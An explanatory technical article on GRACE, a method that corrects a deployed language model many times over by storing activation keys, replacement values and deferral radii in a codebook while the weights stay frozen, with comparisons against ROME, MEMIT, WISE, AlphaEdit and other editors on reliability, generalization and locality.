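# GRACE: lifelong model editing with a codebook of stored activations

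## The problem of correcting the same model many times

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) corrects errors in a deployed language model without changing the model's weights. It is a form of model editing, which means changing a trained model's output on chosen inputs without retraining it. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for lifelong editing, in which the same model receives hundreds or thousands of edits, one after another, as errors appear.

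*Lifelong model editing in large language models*, a Microsoft Research blog post by members of the GRACE team, gives three examples of how models go wrong after release. An election changes the right answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" Courts start using new language for an old topic, so a document needs a different label. A model fabricates a sentence in someone's biography. In each case, an edit pairs an input with the output the model should have produced.

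Retraining could fix any of these errors, but it is too expensive to do for one wrong answer. Training Meta's LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 A100 GPUs. Hartvigsen and colleagues estimate that this cost over $2.4 million and emitted more than 1,000 tons of CO2. It is also largely unknown which training data to add or remove to correct one behavior without changing others. A cheaper alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training on just the failing example. This tends to overfit. The model gives the new answer to unrelated questions, and often fails to give it when the original question is rephrased.

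### Layers, activations and weights

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer before it. These computed vectors are called activations, and they differ from input to input. Each layer computes them using matrices of numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

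Layer $l$ applies a function $f^l$ to its incoming activation $h^{l-1}$, giving $h^l = f^l(h^{l-1})$. The model computes its next token from the last layer's activation.

A correction can change either a weight, which can affect every input that passes through the layer, or an activation, which affects only the input the model is processing at that moment.

### Four earlier editors

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one weight matrix. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They blurred the subject of a sentence ("The Space Needle") with noise, then restored individual activations to see which ones brought the right answer back. The feed-forward modules of the middle layers, at the subject's last token, turned out to be decisive. ROME treats a weight matrix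 $W$ in such a module as a memory: a vector $k$ encoding the subject goes in, and a vector $v = Wk$ encoding what the model recalls about the subject comes out. Gradient descent finds a vector $v_*$ that makes the model output the new answer, and ROME then changes $W$ so that the subject's vector $k_*$ produces it:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which the team estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes which input vectors are common in ordinary text. Of all the changes that insert the fact, this one disturbs those common vectors least.

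*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, a method that writes thousands of facts into a model in one batch. It solves a least-squares problem that balances the new facts against the old ones, and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). The whole batch must be available at the start.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. It trains small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient for a failing example into a better-behaved weight change. Training these networks requires a set of example edits, each with a rephrasing and an unrelated input.

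SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), leaves the base model unchanged and stores edits in an external memory. For each stored edit, a classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within that edit's scope. If the highest probability reaches 0.5, a second small model answers, using the input and the matching edit. Otherwise the base model answers. The classifier and the second model both need training on example edits, with inputs inside and outside each edit's scope. A recent overview, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), groups GRACE with SERAC as an editor with external memory.

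### Why small weight changes add up

ROME's formula minimizes the disturbance to other facts, but does not remove it. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived what is left over. After $n$ edits, the layer's output for some other fact $j$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\langle k_i, k_j\rangle}{\langle k_i, k_i\rangle}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ made to its own fact's output, and $p_{ij}$ measures how much the two facts' input vectors overlap. The angle brackets stand for a dot product weighted by the inverse of ROME's matrix $C$, $\langle a, b\rangle = a^T C^{-1} b$. If no input vectors overlapped, editing would be lossless, but Hu and colleagues found overlap in every layer of every model they examined. A model represents more facts than it has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles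 to each other. Most overlaps are close to zero, and they shrink as models grow.

Small overlaps can add up over many edits. At an overlap of 0.001, one edit has a negligible effect on a fact, but a thousand edits that push it in the same direction shift it as far as a deliberate edit would. Changes in random directions would partly cancel. Later edits also disturb earlier corrections, so the oldest corrections are the most exposed.

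The weights can also grow. In the simplest version of ROME's update, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show,

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_n^{new}\|^2 - \|v_n^{old}\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

so the matrix grows whenever the new output vector is longer than the one it replaces. The new vectors get longer as the matrix gets larger, which closes a feedback loop, and the measured growth is roughly exponential in the number of edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, saw matrices in Llama 3 8B reach more than ten times their original norm under MEMIT. At that size the edited layers drown out the rest of the model.

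Models that are edited repeatedly decline gradually, then collapse. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to insert facts into GPT-J one at a time. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model's accuracy on neighboring facts steadily fell. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost its earlier corrections and its ability to do ordinary language tasks. Their explanation is that layers trained together depend on each other, and the edited layer eventually drifts so far that later layers can no longer use its output.

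ROME's collapse, however, came from single "disabling" edits, not just accumulation. These edits wrecked the model even when made first, and moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. MEMIT had no such edits. It lasted about 1,400 edits in the same kind of test, and its collapse looks cumulative.

Weight editors have improved since. Liu and colleagues rescale each new output vector to a fixed length, which on average more than quadruples the usable run of edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, including Hartvigsen, reached 10,000 edits by constraining the matrix norm and stopping gradient descent early. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent long-lasting editors share a normalization step, and that performance collapses immediately without it. The case for leaving weights alone is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but it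 still has support. Ren and colleagues found that weight editing consistently damaged core abilities, and that a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight editor they tested.

### The lifelong editing problem

Let $f_0$ be the trained model, with frozen weights. After deployment, inputs $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ arrive one by one. Whenever the current model $f$ gives an output for $x_t$ that differs from the correct label $y_t$, an editor must produce an updated $f$ right away. Hartvigsen and colleagues ask three things of it:

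- It outputs the correct label for the failing input: $f(x_t) = y_t$.
- It stays accurate on the inputs that earlier edits corrected, $x_{<t}$.
- It behaves as before on the original training data: $f(x_i) = f_0(x_i)$ for all $x_i$ in $\mathcal{D}_{train}$.

Correcting the same model many times is hard because the editor receives only the failing input $x_t$ and its label $y_t$ for each correction. It has no training data, no rephrasings of the question and no set of example edits to train on. It therefore has to preserve the model's behavior on data it cannot access, and estimate from one example which other inputs the correction should apply to.

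Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that training data is often proprietary or too large to use, and that rephrasings are expensive to collect. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker because the SERAC paper already lists back-translation (translating a question into another language and back) as an automatic way to produce rephrasings.

The restriction also rules out MEND and SERAC in their original form. For its comparison, the GRACE paper trained MEND's networks on the stream of errors itself and replaced SERAC with "Defer", a pair of one-layer networks that learn from the same stream when to override a layer's output and what to replace it with. Both versions are at a disadvantage without the original method's training set, so a poor result for either is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

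The three demands also omit rephrasings. The GRACE paper aims for edits to carry over to similar inputs, but its formal statement does not require it. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a later lifelong editor, requires both the original prompt and a paraphrase to yield the new answer after each edit, and to keep doing so after all subsequent edits.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

Editing research mostly scores editors on three measures. The MEND paper illustrates them with an edit from 2021, when Boris Johnson was the British prime minister:

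| Measure | Test question | The edited model passes if it outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" (the edited input) | "Boris Johnson" |
| Generalization | "Who is the UK PM?" (a rephrasing) | "Boris Johnson" |
| Locality | "What team does Messi play for?" (unrelated) | whatever the unedited model output |

In lifelong editing, each score is the share of such questions that the model passes after all the edits.

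The GRACE paper uses slightly different measures. Its "edit retention rate" is close to reliability. Its "test retention rate" scores the edited model's performance on the model's original test data, which differs slightly from locality. When the edited model repeats the unedited model's wrong answer to a test question, the answer counts as a success under locality but as an error under test retention.

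Locality scores also depend heavily on which unrelated question is asked. A question about Messi is an easy test for an edit about the prime minister. The MEMIT paper describes a harder test, which is to change a model's answer for Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and then ask it what sport Kobe Bryant plays.

It is easy to score well on any one of these measures if the others don't matter. An editor that does nothing has perfect locality but corrects no errors. A lookup table that matches the exact text of each corrected question has perfect reliability and near-perfect locality, but it misses rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?" A system that answered every question with the stored answer of the most similar corrected question would be reliable and handle most rephrasings, but it would also answer "Boris Johnson" when asked about Messi's team if that were the nearest entry. Hartvigsen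 and colleagues make the same point about their own two retention rates, each of which "can be achieved in isolation". GRACE's codebook, a table of stored corrections that each apply within a limited distance, falls between the exact lookup and the nearest-answer rule.

### Where GRACE came from

The method first appeared in a NeurIPS 2022 workshop paper, *Aging with GRACE*, which already addressed lifelong editing and kept the original weights frozen. The full version was published in the main track of NeurIPS 2023.

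The closest predecessor to GRACE is *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), which presents a model for continual learning. A frozen pre-trained encoder turns the input into vectors, the model matches each vector to the nearest key in a fixed set by Euclidean distance, and a decoder predicts from the values paired with those keys. Training on new data updates only the values that the inputs retrieve, so learning in one region doesn't change the others.

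GRACE uses the discrete keys, paired values and Euclidean distance of Träuble and colleagues, but places them inside an existing model. Träuble and colleagues fix their keys before training on the new task, and every input must pass through some of them. GRACE starts with no keys and adds them as errors come in. If an input is far from every key, the original layer processes it as before.

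## How the codebook stores and applies an edit

GRACE attaches its codebook to one model layer that the user picks. Each entry has three parts. The key $k_i$ is the activation that entered the layer when the model got some input wrong. The value $v_i$ is a learned vector that replaces the layer's output. The deferral radius $\epsilon_i$ sets how close to the key another activation must be for GRACE to use the value.

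In practice, the "layer" is a single weight matrix inside a transformer block. One of the models Hartvigsen and colleagues edited is T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. The matrix they chose takes in 1,024 numbers and outputs 512, so a key is twice as long as a value.

### The lookup rule

Whenever an activation $h^{l-1}$ reaches the layer, GRACE measures its distance to every key and finds the nearest one, $k_{i_*}$. The layer's output is then

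$$h^l = \begin{cases} v_{i_*} & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_{i_*}) < \epsilon_{i_*} \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the layer's input activation falls within the radius of a stored key, the later layers continue from that key's stored value. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual on its original weights.

GRACE applies an edit only if the input falls within the nearest key's radius. An input can fall within the wide radius of one key and still go unedited because a closer key has a radius too narrow to include it.

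Here $d$ is Euclidean distance, but the rule works with other distance functions too. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) runs GRACE with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. The same radius covers a different region under each function. An initial radius of 1.0 is common for both, but under cosine distance (as normally defined) it covers every activation within 90 degrees of the key.

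A small experiment in the GRACE paper illustrates the rule. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a three-layer classifier on two groups of points in a plane, then flipped the correct labels in one small region. A single key in the second layer corrected the classifier's predictions in that region and barely changed them elsewhere.

### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

Lookups never change the codebook. It changes only when the model makes an error and the user supplies the right answer. Given a failing input $x_t$ and its label $y_t$, GRACE runs the model up to the chosen layer to get the activation $h^{l-1}$, and finds the distance $d_{min}$ to the nearest key $k_i$. The paper's Algorithm 1 then does one of three things:

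1. If $d_{min} > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$, or the codebook is empty, GRACE adds an entry. Its key is $h^{l-1}$, its value is newly trained, and its radius is the initial radius $\epsilon_{init}$, which the user sets.
2. If $d_{min} \le \epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$ and the model already outputs $y_t$ at the nearest key, GRACE expands that entry, increasing its radius from $\epsilon_i$ to $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$. It adds no new entry.
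3. If $d_{min} \le \epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$ but the model outputs something else at the nearest key, GRACE splits the region. It adds an entry for $h^{l-1}$ and sets both radii to $d_{min}/2$.

The threshold is a sum because a new entry has its own radius. Two balls with radii $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_{init}$ overlap when their centers are closer than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$. If both balls have the same answer, one larger ball can replace them. If they have different answers, the split shrinks them until they "just barely touch", in the words of the Microsoft Research post.

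Expanding the radius by $\epsilon_{init}$ usually extends it past the new input, and the added region may contain inputs that nobody has checked. *HoReN* ran GRACE with a tighter "coverage" rule, which expands the radius only far enough to reach the new input.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and $\epsilon_{init} = 0.5$. Three errors arrive, the first at (0, 0). The second has the same correct label as the first, and the third has a different one.

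| Activation | Label | Distance to A | Threshold | Operation | Radii afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | first | none | none | add key A | A: 0.5 |
| (0, 0.9) | first | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | expand A | A: 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0) | second | 0.6 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | split, adding key B | A: 0.3, B: 0.3 |

The split fixes the third error but undoes the second fix, even though no weight has changed. The activation (0, 0.9) is 0.9 away from A, whose radius is now only 0.3, and about 1.08 away from B. Neither value applies, so the original layer runs and the model gives its original wrong answer.

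Algorithm 1 does not check for this. It keeps no record of inputs it covered by expanding an entry, so someone has to catch the error a second time. When someone does, the distance of 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the input gets its own key with a radius of 0.5. Later splits can shrink that radius, but the input is at distance zero from its key, so it stays covered as long as the radius is above zero.

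GRACE may also have caused the third error. After the expansion, (0.6, 0) lay inside A's radius, so the model gave A's answer there. The unedited model might have answered that input correctly.

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this shrinkage in LLaMA-2-7B. Over 15 consecutive edits, the radii decayed exponentially as edits with different answers collided. Raising the initial radius from 1 to 3, 10 or 500 did not help, probably because of the split rule. With a large $\epsilon_{init}$, nearly every new edit counts as close to an existing key. If their answers differ, the split sets both radii from the distance between the keys, regardless of the initial radius.

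### Training a value

For a new entry, GRACE starts with a random vector $v$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the correct label more likely. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log P_f(y_t \mid x_t,\ h^l = v)$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with $v$ in place of the layer's output. The gradient passes back from the model's output through the later layers to $v$. Those layers stay frozen, so in T5 only the 512 numbers in $v$ change.

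Hartvigsen and colleagues train each value for up to 100 steps, but in the question-answering and classification tasks they stop as soon as the model's output is correct. They needed a learning rate of 1.0, a hundred times the rate that worked best for fine-tuning, because the value can influence the model only by replacing activations at one layer. They also tried starting from the layer's own output instead of a random vector. The choice made almost no difference in an early block of T5, but the random start was worse overall in a late block.

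When GRACE expands an entry, Algorithm 1 leaves the value unchanged. If the value replaces only one token's activation, later layers still process the activations of the new prompt's other tokens, so a value that works for one question may not work for a similar one. *HoReN*, whose editor reuses GRACE's codebook, trains the existing value further on the new prompt.

### When a value never learns the answer

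Gradient descent can also fail to find a value that corrects the model on the entry's own input, in which case even an identical input will need another edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their low success rates when editing a late block of T5. They propose longer training or better optimization methods.

Algorithm 1, as written, cannot recover from this failure. When the same input comes back, its distance to its own key is zero. The model's output at that key is still wrong, so GRACE treats the edit as a conflict and splits the entry. The split sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, which is zero. The lookup rule requires a distance strictly below the radius, so neither entry can ever apply. An implementation can avoid this, as *HoReN* does, by storing the intended label with each entry, comparing new edits with that label, and giving the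 old value more training.

The same problem seems to occur in much larger models. In *HoReN*'s tests on SEA-LION, a model with 32 billion parameters, GRACE got only 46% of the answer tokens right on the edited questions themselves after 100 edits, and 43% after 10,000. If collisions between entries were the main cause, the score should have fallen much further as entries were added, so poorly trained values seem the more likely explanation. *HoReN*'s own values got essentially every token right at the same layer, so the layer was not the obstacle. Those values are trained with a lower learning rate and added to the layer's output instead of replacing it.

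### Which token GRACE replaces

Each token has its own activation, so the user must choose which token's activation to compare with the keys and which tokens' outputs to replace. For text generators, users usually compare the activation of the input's final token.

The type of model determines which tokens' activations GRACE replaces. In a classifier such as BERT, which Hartvigsen and colleagues used to sort court documents by topic, GRACE copies the value to every token. This gives the value strong control over the output and makes it easier to learn. In a text generator such as GPT-2, GRACE replaces only the activation of the prompt's final token. The model attends to that position as it generates each later token, so a single replacement can steer the whole continuation.

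One vector then has to encode an entire answer. The Microsoft Research post describes an edit to GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, about the biography of a guitarist named Brian Hughes. With a single stored value, the model reproduced the target sentence exactly, including his year of birth and the genres he draws on. But Wang and colleagues got weaker results when they used GRACE to correct long passages in 7-billion-parameter models, and suspect that one vector has too little capacity for such passages.

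In T5, Hartvigsen and colleagues compared replacing only the last token with replacing all the input tokens or all tokens. In an early block, replacing only the last token worked best, especially at preserving the model's performance on its original test data. In a late block the order reversed, but few edits succeeded there under any option, so that result is weak evidence.

### Memory and speed

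An entry in T5 takes 1,024 numbers for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius, or 1,537 in total. After 1,000 question-answering edits, the codebook held 137 entries containing 210,569 numbers, equal to 0.35% of the model's parameter count.

The codebook stayed this small because the edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, and many edits shared an entry. For example, five questions about the war in which Carlos W. Colby fought all led to one entry, for "American Civil War". Each value points to one answer, so the codebook needs at least one entry for each distinct answer. When every edit has its own answer, none can share an entry. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed 1,341 entries to correct 1,392 sentences in biographies.

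Lookups also slow the model down. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the slowdown by making 5,000 edits to T5, with an initial radius of only 0.1 so that the codebook would grow quickly. Each of the ten runs ended with roughly 4,500 keys. Inference was 1.32 times slower on average than in the unedited model, and it did not get slower as the codebook grew.

The arithmetic in a lookup grows in proportion to the number of keys times their length. With 4,500 keys of 1,024 numbers each, a lookup takes about 4.6 million multiplications, which is little compared with running a 60-million-parameter model. A GPU can also compare the input with all the keys at once, in a single matrix operation. Most of the delay therefore probably comes from the fixed overhead of each lookup.

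This holds only while the codebook fits in the GPU's memory. A million entries would contain about 1.5 billion numbers, roughly 25 times as many as T5 has parameters. Beyond that limit, the machine has to load and search the keys in pieces, and search time rises with the number of entries.

The figure of 1.32 is not a reliable guide to other models. On LLaMA-3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, *HoReN* measured 100 milliseconds per query for GRACE and 30 milliseconds for AlphaEdit, a weight editor that adds no lookup.

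Memory use also grows. On the same model, GRACE's values took up 4.1 million numbers per 1,000 edits, not counting the keys. WISE, the editor that Wang and colleagues propose, instead writes its edits into a copy of one weight matrix, which has 58.7 million numbers however many edits it holds. GRACE's values alone would pass that size after about 14,000 edits.

Making an edit is fast by comparison. Hartvigsen and colleagues report an average of 0.13 seconds per edit in GPT2-XL, half the time fine-tuning took. *HoReN* reports 1.7 seconds in LLaMA-3.1 8B.

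### Inspecting and removing edits

GRACE stores every correction in the codebook, so a user can detach the codebook, inspect it and delete individual entries. Deleting all of them restores the original model exactly. Weight editors make this much harder because they mix thousands of corrections together in the same matrices. Hartvigsen and colleagues also see the separate codebook as a safeguard. Someone could use any model editor to make a model more hateful, and those edits are hard to trace when they change the weights. With GRACE, an auditor who has the codebook can check which outputs come from which entry.

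However, deleting an entry to remove one edit also removes every other edit that shares the entry, such as all five wordings of the question about Colby. Deletion also doesn't restore a radius that an earlier split reduced. In the worked example, deleting B would leave A's radius at 0.3, so the fix at (0, 0.9) would still be lost.

Because the weights are frozen, the model also retains the old answer. That answer comes back whenever an input falls outside the radius, and anyone who runs the weights without the codebook gets all the original errors. GRACE is therefore poorly suited to removing private or dangerous information, where the aim is for the model not to contain it at all.

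An edit also leaves the model's answers to related questions unchanged. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the U.S. from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic does not change, even though it should now be swine flu.

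## Results against ROME, MEMIT and other editors

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three streams of errors, with a different model for each, and scored each model after the last edit.

### The three tasks of 2023

In the question-answering task, T5 answers short factual questions from memory. It learned to do this on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The 1,000 edits come from zsRE, a question set widely used in editing research. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

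In the court task, BERT sorts U.S. Supreme Court documents by topic. The team trained it on 7,400 cases from 1946 to 1982, then corrected its errors on 931 cases from 1991 to 2009. Labeling rules drift over such a long period, and the team added to the drift by relabeling three topics in the training data only. For instance, First Amendment cases became Civil Rights cases. The number of edits depends on how many errors the model makes along the way, and GRACE made 381 edits.

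The biography task uses 238 Wikipedia-style biographies that GPT-3 wrote, in which annotators had marked the false sentences. Each of the 1,392 edits gives GPT2-XL the text that precedes a false sentence and the real Wikipedia sentence that should follow. Because GPT2-XL assigned low probability even to the accurate sentences, the team first fine-tuned it on those sentences, mixed with ordinary web text.

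The score for biographies is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It ranges upward from 1, which means perfect prediction, and a score of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Before editing, GPT2-XL's perplexity was 15.98 on web text like its original training data and 132.7 on the sentences it was supposed to learn. On those sentences, it typically gave the correct token a probability below 1%.

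The table shows the main results. "Original" is performance on the model's original kind of data, and "edits" is performance on the stream of corrections.

| Editor | zsRE original (F1) | zsRE edits (F1) | Court original (accuracy) | Court edits (accuracy) | Biographies original (perplexity) | Biographies edits (perplexity) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 15.98 | 132.7 |
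| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1,449.3 | 28.14 |
| Fine-tuning with retraining | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2,394.3 | 35.34 |
| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1,369.8 | 1,754.9 |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 8,183.7 | 133.3 |
| Memory | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 25.47 | 79.30 |
| ROME | not run | not run | not run | not run | 30.28 | 103.82 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 15.84 | 7.14 |

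"Fine-tuning with retraining" periodically restarts from the original model and trains it on all the edits so far. "Memory" is a variant of GRACE that blends 50 learned vectors for every input instead of looking up the nearest key, so no input passes through unchanged.

GRACE is the only editor that does well in both columns of every task. In the biography task, it left perplexity on original text unchanged and lowered perplexity on the edited sentences to 7.14, a typical probability of about 14% per token. ROME nearly doubled perplexity on original text and barely improved it on the edited sentences. Fine-tuning learned the new sentences fairly well but ruined the model for everything else. Memory failed despite resembling GRACE in most other ways, which suggests that much of GRACE's success comes from its discrete lookup, which can leave an input alone.

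GRACE also made each model somewhat worse. T5's score fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on its original questions, and BERT's fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on older cases. The paper also describes the 0.99 as BERT's training accuracy, so the real drop may be smaller. GPT2-XL's perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.00 on biography sentences that were already accurate. Since the weights were frozen, these losses must come from inputs that fell within the radius of a key meant for other inputs.

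### What these numbers can bear

The 2023 results are good evidence that GRACE beats fine-tuning on a long stream of errors, but weaker evidence that it beats the specialized editors. Defer's scores on zsRE are identical to the unedited model's, so it seems to have made no lasting corrections, and MEND did worse than the unedited T5. Both ran without the training sets that their original designs need.

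ROME appears only in the biography task, because its inventors proposed it only for GPT models. The task also suits ROME badly, because the edits are whole sentences instead of short facts, with almost six per person on average. ROME's input vector encodes only the subject, so a later sentence about the same person probably overwrote the earlier ones. The choice of layer may also have hurt ROME's results. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that all editors edited the same layer, which in GPT2-XL was the 36th of 48, while ROME's own tracing experiments point to the middle layers.

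Hartvigsen and colleagues left MEMIT out of their results because it makes its edits "simultaneously, not over time", so the results cannot show whether GRACE is better than MEMIT.

The zsRE edits also cover only 200 different questions, so their number overstates the variety in that task. Because all five wordings of each question went through the stream, the score of 0.96 covers wordings that GRACE had the chance to correct and does not measure generalization to new ones.

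### MEMIT one edit at a time, and in one batch

Wang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in 2024, on models about a hundred times the size of T5. They drew 1,000 separate records from zsRE, each with one rephrasing and one unrelated question. After all 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, the scores were:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
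| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

ROME and MEMIT broke the model early when they edited one fact at a time. MEMIT's reliability was 0.84 after one edit, 0.58 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred. GRACE kept its corrections and left unrelated answers alone, but it hardly ever gave the corrected answer to a rephrased question. Results followed the same pattern on Mistral-7B, another model of about the same size, where GRACE scored only 0.02 on generalization.

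MEMIT does far better in a single batch, but it is then solving an easier problem. In lifelong editing, each edit starts from the model that the previous edit produced:

$$f_t = \text{MEMIT}(f_{t-1}, x_t, y_t)$$

In the batch version, MEMIT sees every error at once and changes the original model a single time:

$$f_T = \text{MEMIT}(f_0, \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_T, y_T)\})$$

An editor that applies all its edits at once can balance the new facts against each other, and it avoids building on weights that earlier edits have distorted. However, nobody gets a correction until the whole list is complete. If the list holds a thousand errors, the first user to report one would keep getting the wrong answer until the last had been reported.

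The batch result still has practical value, because an operator could save up errors and rerun MEMIT on the original weights every night. If a day's delay is acceptable, this would correct many more rephrasings than GRACE does. It would also disturb much unrelated behavior, and the damage grows with the number of edits. At 3,000 edits, batch MEMIT scored 0.58 on reliability, 0.53 on generalization and 0.47 on locality, while GRACE scored 0.96, 0.03 and 1.00.

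Wang and colleagues also repeated the biography task with 600 edits. They dropped the longest passages because these did not fit in their GPUs' memory, so their results are not directly comparable with the 2023 results.

| Editor | LLaMA-2-7B edits (perplexity) | LLaMA-2-7B locality | Mistral-7B edits (perplexity) | Mistral-7B locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.4 | – | 19.4 | – |
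| GRACE | 9.34 | 1.00 | 9.57 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 104.93 | 0.02 | 241.17 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 107.61 | 0.02 | 132.30 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 13.47 | 0.94 | 7.28 | 0.95 |
| WISE | 3.12 | 0.99 | 5.21 | 0.93 |

In this comparison, batch MEMIT learned the sentences better than GRACE on Mistral-7B and worse on LLaMA-2-7B, with only slight damage elsewhere. GRACE's large lead over ROME on biographies therefore does not extend to MEMIT when MEMIT's edits are made in a batch. After editing with ROME or sequential MEMIT, both models gave the correct sentences a lower probability than before any editing.

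### Newer editors and longer streams

By 2026, ROME and MEMIT were no longer the strongest weight editors. *HoReN*, from May of that year, compares GRACE with two newer ones. AlphaEdit makes MEMIT-style updates, but first removes the part of each weight change that would alter the layer's output for a sample of facts worth preserving. UltraEdit computes each change directly from one forward pass and one gradient, and rescales it using running statistics of the activations it has seen. These are the results on zsRE with LLaMA-3.1 8B:

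| Editor | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generalization, 1,000 | Locality, 1,000 | Reliability, 10,000 edits | Generalization, 10,000 | Locality, 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
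| *HoReN*'s editor | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

GRACE's scores barely change between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, and no weight editor matches that stability. AlphaEdit collapsed between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. UltraEdit did not collapse, but it changed more than half of the model's output on unrelated questions. But for a stream of 1,000 edits, a weight editor can now be the better choice. On SEA-LION, the 32-billion-parameter model, AlphaEdit scored 0.97, 0.77 and 0.95 on the three measures, while GRACE scored 0.43, 0.02 and 1.00. The paper's own editor, which matches keys differently from GRACE, had the strongest results in the benchmark.

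GRACE's reliability on SEA-LION contradicts the paper's summary, which gives GRACE's reliability and locality as 0.99 or above "on every row". Locality stays at 1.00 throughout, but reliability depends on the model. After 10,000 edits, reliability was 1.00 on Qwen2.5 7B and on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but 0.60 on GPT-OSS-20B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.83 after 1,000 edits.

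Both of these later comparisons come from teams that developed rival methods. The *HoReN* team ran GRACE with its default learning rate and an initial radius of 1 on every model, but for its own editor it chose a matching threshold and one other setting separately for each model. On GPT-OSS-20B it also placed the codebooks in an attention layer instead of the usual feed-forward layer. GRACE's low reliability on the two largest models may therefore be partly due to poor settings. Its low generalization is harder to dismiss because two separate teams found it on every model they tried.

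### Teacher forcing and other help in the scoring

Editing scores can also overstate how well the edited model would perform in use. A common reason is teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. For example, the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", which we can treat as two tokens, one for each name. A model that would have started with "Juan" still receives "Horacio" before it predicts the surname. If it then predicts "Coppola", it scores one out of two, even though it would not have produced "Horacio Coppola" on its own.

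Scoring with teacher forcing can give a model substantial credit for wrong answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, collected zsRE questions that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered wrongly. Under teacher forcing, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right.

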